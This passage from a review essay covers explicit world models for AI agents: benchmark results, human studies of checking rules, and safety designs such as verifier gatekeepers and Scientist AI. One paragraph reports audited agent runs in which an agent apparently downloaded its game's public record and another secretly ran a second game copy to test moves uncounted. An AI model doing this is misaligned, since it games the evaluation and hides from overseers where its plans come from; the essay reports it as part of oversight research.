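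An overseer can partly answer the third question for a neural model by giving the model a state and an action, then applying the probe to the vector it predicts. In the two-room world, 400 such queries would cover every combination of state and action. In a larger world, someone has to choose which queries to run.

The fourth question is harder because a probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. To train a probe for slipping, someone must already suspect that the floor is slippery and have labelled examples. Someone reading the rules can learn about slipping from rule 2 without suspecting it beforehand. Under the frame assumption, the reader can also learn what the model doesn't predict. Establishing that from a network's activations would require a complete account of the network.

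## What explicit rules gain and cost in experiments

An overseer can learn more from rules than from activations, but developers also care how much experience an agent needs, how well it performs and how much it costs to run. Researchers have compared rule-based agents with others on all three. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the rules, because the rule-based agent often gets help that the others don't, such as named objects, written instructions or a search algorithm.

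### How much experience the agent needs

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report some very large reductions in environment steps. They gave Codex, running the language model GPT-6 Astra, the source code of 16 simulated tasks and counted every step it took in the environment while it wrote its policies. The table shows how many steps each method needed to reach a set level of performance.

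| Task | Coding agent with source code | DreamerV3 | Reinforcement learning without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and open a door | 1,789 | 400,000 | Never |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 3,651 | 3,100,000 | Never |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 20,316 | 1,100,000 | 2,133,333 |
| Walk on two legs | 529,773 | 2,166,667 | 633,333 |

A control experiment suggests that most of the saving probably comes from having a capable coding agent rather than from the readable world model. A second coding agent, given the task descriptions but not the source code, also reached 100% success on all four grid worlds within the same limit of 1,600 practice episodes. Over the 16 tasks, the agent with source code scored higher on eight, lower on three and the same on five. The coding agents may also have seen these public benchmarks in training.

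Source code mattered much more when the agent couldn't practise. In a simulated kitchen with four jobs to do, both agents learned from recordings alone. On one set of recordings with few complete successes, the agent's programs finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes with source code and 3% without it. The recorded rewards showed that a job was done but not which one, and the source code supplied that information.

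On nine simulated walking and running tasks, again with recordings only, the programs averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for a standard learning method.

These results are for correct rules that people wrote. PoE-World, which learns its rules, beat PPO at Pong after far less play, but PPO overtook it when given 20 million steps.

### Accurate programs and good play

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested how accurately a language model can turn a game's instructions and five recorded playthroughs into a program. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program, and software turned the recorded steps into tests. Gemini then repaired the program until it passed every test or the budget ran out. Gemini produced a correct program for all five games in which nothing is hidden, including two that the researchers had invented.

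Card games are harder because the planner also has to guess what the opponent holds. Gemini therefore wrote a second program, which proposes a history of hidden deals and moves. The tests check whether that history would have produced what the player saw. The table shows how both programs did on new games.

| Game | Calls to the language model | Tests passed by the world model | Tests passed by the guessing program |
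|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4.4 | 99.8% | 100% |
| Quadranto (new) | 6 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Bargaining | 23 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Hand of war (new) | 144 | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Gin rummy | 500 | 74.6% | 53.8% |

Lehrach and colleagues blame gin rummy's scoring, which has several stages, each with its own conditions. The recordings in this test also revealed the hidden cards. When the researchers withheld those cards, the guessing program for gin rummy passed fewer than 10% of new tests.

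In the five open games, a planner using the written program did about as well as one using the game's true code, so the programs were accurate enough to play with. The planner also beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. That result is weaker evidence for the programs, because the planner simulated 1,000 continuations before each move, while Gemini chose its moves directly.

A planner can still lose with a highly accurate world model. For *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín added a tie-break rule to a small board game. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A world model without the rule can pass every test on random games, and it gets at least 98% of states right in competent play. But a planner using this model won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against a planner with the full rules, compared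 with 49.5% in an even match. Aguilar Martín removed the rule by hand for this measurement, then confirmed the effect with a program written by a language model.

The expected harm from such a gap is

expected harm = cost in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule and N is the number of games in the test. This is the same calculation as for the slip-free trips past the lava. At 2.5%, a test of 20 random games misses the rule 60% of the time and a test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time.

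When the instructions left out the rule, the language models (versions of GPT-5.4) didn't infer it, even from recordings chosen to show it. In another game, a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games but failed when Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game played by a trusted planner. An agent in an unfamiliar world couldn't run that second test, because it would have no trusted planner.

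None of these experiments compares a program with a neural dynamics model. Concept-Grounded World Models did stay accurate for longer than LeWorldModel, but people had given them the correct rules.

### When the world changes

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of adaptation. Its system, WorldCloner, learns rules whose preconditions are intervals. If the agent moves right from column 2, the first rule covers only that column. After a similar move from column 8, the learner extends the interval to columns 2 to 8, so the rule now covers five columns where the agent has not tested it. If the agent then hits a wall in column 5, the learner splits the interval around that column and adds a separate rule for the wall.

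After training, WorldCloner stops learning and checks for failed predictions. It starts learning again if the same rule fails twice in a row. The rules then generate imagined steps, which make up 40% of the training data for a neural policy.

Balloch and colleagues changed the rules of small grid worlds after training and counted the steps each agent needed to recover. The figures are averages over three runs.

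| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Didn't adapt | 83,000 |

DreamerV2, a 2021 version of Dreamer, adapted faster than WorldCloner when the key changed and about as fast when the lava became deadly. But it needed far more computation. For the changed key, it used 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

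In the last row, the lava becomes harmless, which opens a shortcut. DreamerV2 trains its policy only in imagination, where the lava was still deadly. The old route still worked, so the agent never touched the lava and its model was never corrected. An explicit rule about lava would also stay wrong until the agent stepped in. WorldCloner found the shortcut through small variations in its behaviour, but so did PPO, which has no world model, so the result is better evidence for exploration than for rules.

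WorldCloner can correct a rule after one contrary observation, but its policy took nearly a million steps to adapt (first row). Dreamer also trains its policy separately, so its policy can lag behind a corrected world model too.

A coding agent can change the policy directly. Zhang and colleagues took a program for avoiding moving obstacles and ran it in a smaller room with random starting positions, where it succeeded 15% of the time. Codex revised it once, using the new environment's source code but no practice, and success rose to 100%. The same approach was less reliable in StarCraft battles. Revising a program for 8 units against 9 produced one that won 94% of battles with 10 against 11, but a revision for 27 against 30 never won. When the units could see further, revision lowered the win rate from 98% to 71%. Every revision used the environment's source code, so it is unclear from these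 tests how much of the gain came from that code and how much from the coding agent.

### Replay verification in practice

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the agent has to discover even how to win. Its score is called relative human action efficiency. For each completed level, the score is a human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared (*Algebraic World Model*, 2026). If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 25 gets 64% and one that takes 40 gets 25%. An agent that takes fewer actions than the baseline can get up to 115% on a level, according to *VISTA* (2026), but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

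Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that keeps a Python model of each game and tests it by replay verification:

1. The model reconstructs a level's starting state and draws the screen. The drawing has to match the recorded screen in all 4,096 cells.
2. The model applies the recorded actions one by one. Each predicted screen has to match the recorded one in the same way.
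3. On finished levels, the agent's planner has to find a plan that wins inside the model.

Another program, the plan executor, compares the predicted outcome with the actual one after each real action and stops at the first mismatch. The agent could still bypass the executor and act directly.

With GPT-5.5, this agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.1%. With GPT-5.4, it finished 8 and averaged 41.3%.

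Rodionov also audited earlier runs, whose results he discarded. One agent had apparently downloaded a public record of its game, and another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without them counting. A second copy is a perfect world model, so an overseer who read only that agent's Python model could have missed where its plan came from. Rodionov then hid the games' names, cut off internet access and blocked second copies.

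### A program or a written description

The first study couldn't show which part of the design helped, so Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four variants of a simpler agent:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Program:** it also has to maintain a program that simulates the game and another that plans.
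- **Simplified program:** it also gets regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- **Verified program:** it also gets fixed templates, replay checks and instructions to reproduce every screen exactly.

Each variant played each of the 25 public games four times, once for each combination of two language models and two levels of reasoning effort. The last column compares token use, weighted by the price of each kind of token.

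| Language model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Verified program | Cost of verified program relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |

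Requiring a program changed the score by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points in the four settings. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Adding simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

The verified program came first every time. If all four variants were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 256, so the consistent ranking is better evidence than any single margin. But the templates and the replay checks were introduced together, so the gain may not come from replay alone.

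Extra reasoning gained points with fewer tokens than using a verified program. With GPT-5.5, the text variant at extra-high effort scored 72.5 and used 68 million weighted tokens, while the verified program at high effort scored 65.6 and used 205 million.

Each variant played each game only once per setting, and luck can strongly affect the score in a single game. The verified program with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other settings. A score of 100 on that game would have raised its average by 3.8 points, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over the text variant in that setting.

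The text variant could also write and run code at any time, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator. The experiment therefore compares two ways for a coding agent to record its hypotheses. It doesn't include a neural dynamics model, so it can't show whether rules work better than one.

Rodionov later ran improved versions of two variants with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the verified program scored 98.8 and the text variant 96.0. Both finished all 183 levels, and the text variant used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verified program cost 3.4 times as much as the text variant. At extra-high effort, the scores were 99.0 and 92.3, and the text variant left five levels unfinished.

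A developer who only wanted a high score would have little reason to spend 3.4 times as much to gain 2.8 points. An overseer might still want the program because it can run without a language model to interpret it.

These scores may partly reflect what the models learned about the games in training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, and a language model could recognise a game from its screens even with the name hidden. Such prior knowledge could also shrink the gap between variants, since an agent that has it needs a simulator less.

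### Later results on the same games

By October 2026, scores on the public games no longer distinguished the best systems. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports a score of 100 on all 25 games for an agent that runs Claude Opus 5 and tests executable models against past and new observations. The agent used 858 million tokens, mostly repeated input, which would cost about $778 at list prices, or $31 per game. *Algebraic World Model* reports 99.9 with the same language model, but its officially counted clears in 22 games came after uncounted sessions in the same run, so its score isn't comparable with those from Rodionov's single attempts.

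Wu also found that, in one game, the agent needed information that appeared only in the animation between moves. Rodionov's replay checks compare only settled screens, so a model could pass them without accounting for such information.

The results in *Schema* are less favourable to written descriptions. A version with a prose model scored 58.8, well short of the human-level efficiency the paper reports for the full system. Other versions show why a correct program isn't enough by itself. In one level, an agent without a planner had a program that passed all 252 replay checks, but it had to work out its routes itself and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. Under the squared score, that difference alone would cut the level's result to about a thirteenth of the full system's, before any cap.

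In another version, which had no verification, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse the stations that restore its energy. It carried on for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, returned to a used station and ran out of energy. Across ten games, 58% of actions came after a prediction had already failed. Rodionov's ablation didn't directly test this use of a world model. The plan executor was in the verified variant's workspace, but no prompt mentioned it.

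### Measured and assumed differences

| Claim about explicit rules | Measured | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| They reduce the experience an agent needs | With source code, a coding agent needed 1,789 steps to learn a task that took DreamerV3 400,000 (Zhang and colleagues) | That the readable code caused the saving, since an agent without it also solved the task |
| They predict more accurately than neural models | Concept-Grounded World Models, with correct rules supplied, outlasted LeWorldModel | That rules learned from experience would do the same |
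| An accurate program supports good play | Planners with written programs matched planners with the true code in five open games (Lehrach and colleagues) | That the tests cover every rule that matters in competent play |
| They adapt faster to change | WorldCloner beat DreamerV2 in one of three changes and needed far fewer policy updates (Balloch and colleagues) | That explicit rules, and not exploration, explain the one clear win |
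| A program works better than a written description | The change in score ranged from −7.7 to +4.1 points (Rodionov) | That either form has a general advantage |
| Replay verification improves results | The verified program beat text in all six matched comparisons, at 1.8 to 3.4 times the token cost (Rodionov) | That replay itself caused the gain, and that it would hold on unseen games |
| They cost less computation overall | Separate costs for particular systems, such as $31 per game for Kepler (Wu) | Any overall saving over a neural dynamics model on the same task |

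## How well people can check a set of rules

One possible advantage of explicit rules is that people can check them, which game scores and token counts don't measure. An overseer can check rules in several ways, and experiments since 2018 have tested how well people do some of these.

### Five ways to inspect the rules

An overseer of the original two-room world can start by reading the four rules. This requires no tools and can reveal something the overseer hadn't thought to ask about, but how well it works depends heavily on how closely the overseer reads.

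Checking what would happen in a particular case takes less effort. The overseer picks a state and an action, runs `transition` and looks at the result. A program could also try every action in every state the agent can reach. It would list 12 moves that could destroy the agent, four from each of the three cells beside the lava. Three lead straight into the lava, and the other nine carry a 5% risk.

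An overseer can record what they already know as tests. Each test specifies a state, an action and what the model should predict, for example that an agent moving right from the cell below the lava sometimes slips into the lava. Software can rerun all the tests whenever the learner changes a rule. Replay verification is similar, but its cases come from the agent's past, while an overseer can write a test for something that has never happened.

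Editing a rule and rerunning the planner shows how much the plan depends on that rule. When the rule sets the chance of slipping at 5%, the planner takes the detour, which is worth 37 points. If the overseer changes the chance to 4%, the direct route is worth 37.04 points and the planner switches to it. The overseer then knows that the chance of slipping needs careful measurement.

Finally, software can check whether any sequence of actions leads to a forbidden state. It starts with a set, R₀, that contains only the current state, and keeps adding the states that could come next:

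Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {s′ : p(s′|s,a) > 0 for some s in Rₙ and some action a}

When a round adds no new states, the set contains every state the agent could ever reach. In the two-room world, these include states in which the agent is destroyed, because nothing stops it from walking into the lava. If the overseer bans the 12 risky moves and repeats the check, the set no longer includes those states, and the agent can still reach the goal along the bottom row. The second check proves that every plan without the banned moves is safe, provided the rules are right.

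That condition matters because all five methods examine the model, not the room. If rule 2 were missing, the list of risky moves would shrink from 12 to 3, and the software would prove that the direct route is safe.

### Questioning a model about its mechanisms

*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* makes questioning part of how an agent learns. Its Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model (ESBM), which plays Atari-style games, contains predicates, weighted rules for choosing actions, short procedures and a "mechanism memory", which is the world model. Each entry in this memory includes the conditions under which it applies, a prediction, a confidence level and the recordings that support it.

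A component called the challenger writes questions aimed at the model's weak spots, such as recent deaths and uncertain entries. A separate answerer sees parts of the model and excerpts from recordings, but not the correct answer, and has to cite evidence. The score for N questions is

A = (1/N) Σ cᵢeᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and eᵢ is 1 if the evidence supports it. A correct guess without evidence therefore earns nothing.

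The researchers also tested the mechanism memory by running it. They restored a saved point in the game, took the same actions in the game and in the memory, and compared what changed. Some of these action sequences differed from anything in the recordings. A decision tree trained on the same data served as a baseline.

| Game | "What if" questions answered correctly with evidence | Changes predicted correctly from saved points | The same, decision tree |
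|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 96% | 61% | 21% |
| Seaquest | 79% | 55% | 17% |
| Kingkong | 95% | 38% | 14% |

In Kingkong, an overseer who only asked questions would have got a much better impression of the model than one who ran it. Part of the gap is probably because predicting is harder. A question can have a short answer, while a prediction has to get moving hazards and their timing right. A correct answer could also come straight from an entry in the model. Such a question tests whether the answerer can report what the model contains, and the entry could still be wrong in cases that earlier checks didn't cover.

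ESBM also automates editing a rule and rerunning the agent. By default, it keeps an edit only if it improves the game score, the answers or the predictions by enough, without making either of the others much worse. Software wrote and answered the questions, so the figures don't show how well a person would do with the same model.

### Following the whole model or only its parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes several meanings of "transparent", two of which matter here. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

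A rough calculation shows how quickly the two come apart. It assumes that a reader spends 10 seconds on each line.

| Length of model | Time to read it once | Pairs of lines that might interact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lines | 50 seconds | 10 |
| 100 lines | 17 minutes | 4,950 |
| 4,000 lines | 11 hours | About 8 million |

A reader can easily understand both the parts of a five-line model and how the whole model behaves. With 100 lines, a patient reader can still trace a single prediction but would struggle to foresee what the program does in every situation. A 4,000-line model like PoE-World's is at best decomposable, meaning that a reader can understand each part on its own. Someone might understand the program for ladders perfectly and still not know whether another program changes its effect.

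Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree can be huge, but each prediction follows only one path through it. Software could similarly shorten the work of reading a long rule list by showing only the rules that apply to a given case. This would make individual predictions simulatable, though the overseer would still have to choose which predictions to check.

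People can misread the parts of a decomposable model. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. The weight of a law likewise depends on which other laws are in the model. Misleading names can make a part seem intuitive when it isn't. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems aren't intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

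### People checking formal rules

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. A statement might require a robot to reach a flag within 20 steps and never touch an opponent. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting map and a specification, which is a set of constraints on the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They earned more money for correct answers.

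On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well when the specification was valid, but were wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. An overseer of the two-room world would make the same mistake if they confirmed that the agent can reach the goal but never looked for plans that end in the lava.

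Writing the specifications in English, or drawing them as decision trees, didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

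Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which students and researchers with some training in logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better, although they too had more trouble with sequences that broke the rule. They chose between two answers instead of three, so the accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Still, judging one sequence is plausibly easier than judging every possible plan, and software can check every plan when the world is small enough.

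Researchers had often assumed that people could read such formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

In a 2024 follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The subtitle, "Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)", suggests that the task remained difficult.

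### Noticing what a clear model gets wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

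People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights.

The most worrying result for oversight was that people who saw the model's weights corrected a large error less than people who saw only its prediction. The model's estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

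Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

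The apartment model's mistake resembles a missing slip rule. The displayed weights were all part of the model, but the model left out the important fact. An overseer might therefore do better to write down what should happen beside the lava before looking at the rules.

### What slows readers down

Some kinds of complexity are harder for readers than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants read short sets of if-then rules about which meals or medicines would suit an alien, a fictional subject chosen so that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

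There were three kinds of question. Simulation questions asked what the rules would recommend, and verification questions asked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. Counterfactual questions asked whether changing one of the facts would change the answer.

| Change to the rules or the question | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second longer |
| One more term in each recommendation | About 2 seconds longer |
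| One more defined concept | About 6 seconds longer |
| Writing definitions out in place instead of naming them | 8 to 13 seconds shorter |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation | 9 to 21 seconds longer |

Repeating the same terms in several lines made little difference. None of the changes to the rules had a clear effect on accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But they got counterfactual questions wrong more often than simulation questions.

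These results point to a problem for learners that invent their own predicates. In the system of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues, 28 of the 43 rules define new predicates, the kind of complexity that slowed readers most. Such definitions make a model shorter but may not make it easier to read. A display that replaces each invented predicate with its definition might help, but the text would soon become very long if there were many layers of definitions.

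People are slow and prone to mistakes when they answer counterfactual questions, but these are the questions an overseer most needs a world model to answer. If the rules are code, a computer can answer them immediately.

### From these experiments to learned world models

None of these experiments asked people to check a learned world model, and there may be no experiment yet that does. The closest is *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 people. In the trial, 37 people received explanations of an agent's behaviour in a modified version of the survival game Crafter. It tested whether the explanations helped people recognise why the agent had failed, so even a large benefit would not show whether people can find a bad rule before it causes a failure.

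Other recent studies had people learn a world by exploring it. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people explored small grid worlds and then solved problems about them. The paper's "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so it represents an engaged participant rather than a typical one. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3 games and represents their beliefs as rules with a condition and an effect, much like laws. This suggests that the format can express how people think about such games. But someone who has worked out a rule by playing knows far more about it than someone who reads it thousands of lines into a program.

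How far the older results apply depends on the overseer's task. Siu and colleagues tested constraints on plans rather than rules about how a world responds, but their participants had to consider everything the rules allowed, as must someone checking a world model for dangers. People would probably still tend to answer "valid", because earlier studies with other formal languages found the same tendency. The exact figure of 45% is weak evidence of how a programmer reading Python would do, because none of these experiments used code.

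The participants also worked without tools, most were not specialists, and the rules were at most a few dozen lines long. A professional overseer would have more time and could run the model, which should help a lot. But a world model used in practice could be a hundred times as long, and its flaws might be much harder to spot than one like a third bathroom.

Even with a tool for querying an agent's behaviour, an overseer who enters the wrong query would get a correct answer to a question they didn't mean to ask. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants used an interface to query the behaviour of an agent that drove among other cars. Most soon got used to the interface, but some confused "the agent is behind a car" with "a car is behind the agent". Others didn't understand how to add constraints to a query and left them out.

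### Language models as readers

A language model can read 4,000 lines in far less than 11 hours and answer questions about them in English. This weakens the case for human-readable rules, since only the language model would need to understand them. But the overseer would then depend on a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read directly, which is what explicit rules were meant to avoid.

Readable rules still help when an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose the language model reports that line 2,310 lets the agent walk beside lava without slipping. The overseer can read that line and run one case to confirm it. ESBM makes this kind of spot check possible by requiring answers to cite evidence.

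Spot checks can't confirm a language model's report that none of the 4,000 lines is dangerous, because the model has no line to cite. Someone would have to read every line, or software would have to check every reachable state. Such a report is also open to doubt, because people and a language model barely agreed when they checked the same generated planning rules for errors.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) gives a way to measure what a reader learns from a description. It uses small interactive worlds, each with five to eight facts about its hidden rules. A reader sees only a written note about the world and answers a multiple-choice question on each fact. Each answer is used to grade the note as right, wrong or silent on that fact. Separating wrong from silent is useful because a note that leaves out a slip rule is silent on it. But the quiz depends on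 a designer who already knows all the facts, and someone overseeing an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have that knowledge.

People can also contribute without reading any rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language, and software works out the formula. For world models, if one candidate includes rule 2 and another doesn't, software could find a case where their predictions differ, and a person could say whether an agent that moves right below the lava might slip. This would avoid asking people to approve a whole set of rules, which Siu and colleagues found they do too readily. It would only work if at least one candidate included the rule.

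*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that explicit symbols will become more important for people even if AI systems stop needing them for their own reasoning. Human minds have limited capacity, so people will still need specifications, explanations and formal guarantees to supervise machines. This is a good argument for giving overseers something they can read, but the agent might not use it to plan, so they would still have to test separately whether it matches the agent's behaviour.

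## Safety proposals that rely on a readable world model

Reading an agent's world model helps little if the agent doesn't use that model to choose its actions. Three safety proposals avoid this problem by keeping the world model separate from any agent. In Guaranteed Safe AI, separate software checks an agent's actions against the world model. Scientist AI answers questions about the world and has no goals of its own. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes building a world model that people would study like a textbook.

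### Checking actions against a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs, each with three parts. The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, and the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

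In the original two-room world, the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of destruction per trip. Any agent could propose a route, even a neural network that nobody can interpret. The verifier would use the four rules to reject the direct route, which has a 5% risk, and accept the detour. This design doesn't need behavioural faithfulness, as long as the agent can't bypass the verifier. But the rules still have to be accurate, their symbols have to mean what their names suggest, and people have to be able to understand them.

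Without a world model, the verifier could check only the outputs, for example that the agent never sends two moves at once. It could not check whether a move ends in the lava, because that depends on the room. Dalrymple and colleagues also think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

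They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The ranking depends largely on what people can check:

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions in chosen cases |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote, such as those in the scientific literature |
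| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with machine learning | The whole model, which experts in the field audit |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | The proof and the laws it starts from |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification |

Dreamer's model would be at Level 1. Programs written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Experts could therefore move a 4,000-line program up a level by reading it, without changing its code.

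According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof of any length, so people don't have to read the proofs. They still have to judge the world model and the specification. A 1% limit on destruction is easy to write down, but a rule against harming people needs a definition of harm, and a definition that works in ordinary cases may fail once a capable system searches for ways to satisfy the rule.

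### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it in 2024. ARIA planned to show frontier AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifier, which it called a gatekeeper.

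AI then progressed faster than the programme's leaders had expected, and ARIA cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised machine-learning systems. In an interview about the decision (ARIA, 2025), the leaders said they would probably not have selected any of the applicants, because they expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, explains in the revised programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million for that phase went into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

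According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Earlier projects on physical systems can still finish. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

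Software is a good place to start because its world model can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues' world model for translating a program into another language contains only limits on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. Ammann cites as a precedent an American defence programme in which formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Such proofs took people a great deal of effort, but the new tools should let AI do most of this work.

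Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence that AI can write proofs at scale, but much weaker evidence that people can audit a model of a hospital or a power grid, which the original plan also required.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors. Its original version, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggests using such a system to help people build more capable AI, a task that would be especially dangerous to give to agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a newer design and a safety argument. Bengio leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the system. The design works as follows:

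1. **Labelling the data.** Software separates facts from claims. If a note on the wall reads "The floor is safe", the data records only that someone wrote the note. Whether the floor is safe becomes a separate statement with an unknown truth value.
2. **Predicting.** A neural network, the Predictor, estimates the probability of a statement, given the data and the question's context. It should come close to the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining prior assumptions with all the evidence.
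3. **Explaining.** A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of each and averages over them.
4. **Withholding risky answers.** A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether giving the answer would make a specified harm more likely. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

The averaging in step 3 uses the law of total probability:

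P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X|z)

Suppose X is "the agent is destroyed on the direct route" and the Explainer proposes that the floor beside the lava may be slippery. Suppose also that the Predictor gives this a 40% probability and estimates the risk of destruction at 5% if the floor is slippery and zero if it isn't. Together, these estimates imply that the probability of X is 40% × 5%, or 2%. If the Predictor's direct estimate for X were 0.1%, the two figures would conflict, and training penalises such conflicts. An overseer who had never thought about slipping could learn of the danger from the explanation, but only if the Explainer proposed it.

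In the underlying theory, the world model is a probability distribution over causal models written as programs, and simpler programs can start with higher probabilities. In practice, the neural network approximates the answers this distribution would give, so people can read the statements behind a particular answer but not a full set of rules.

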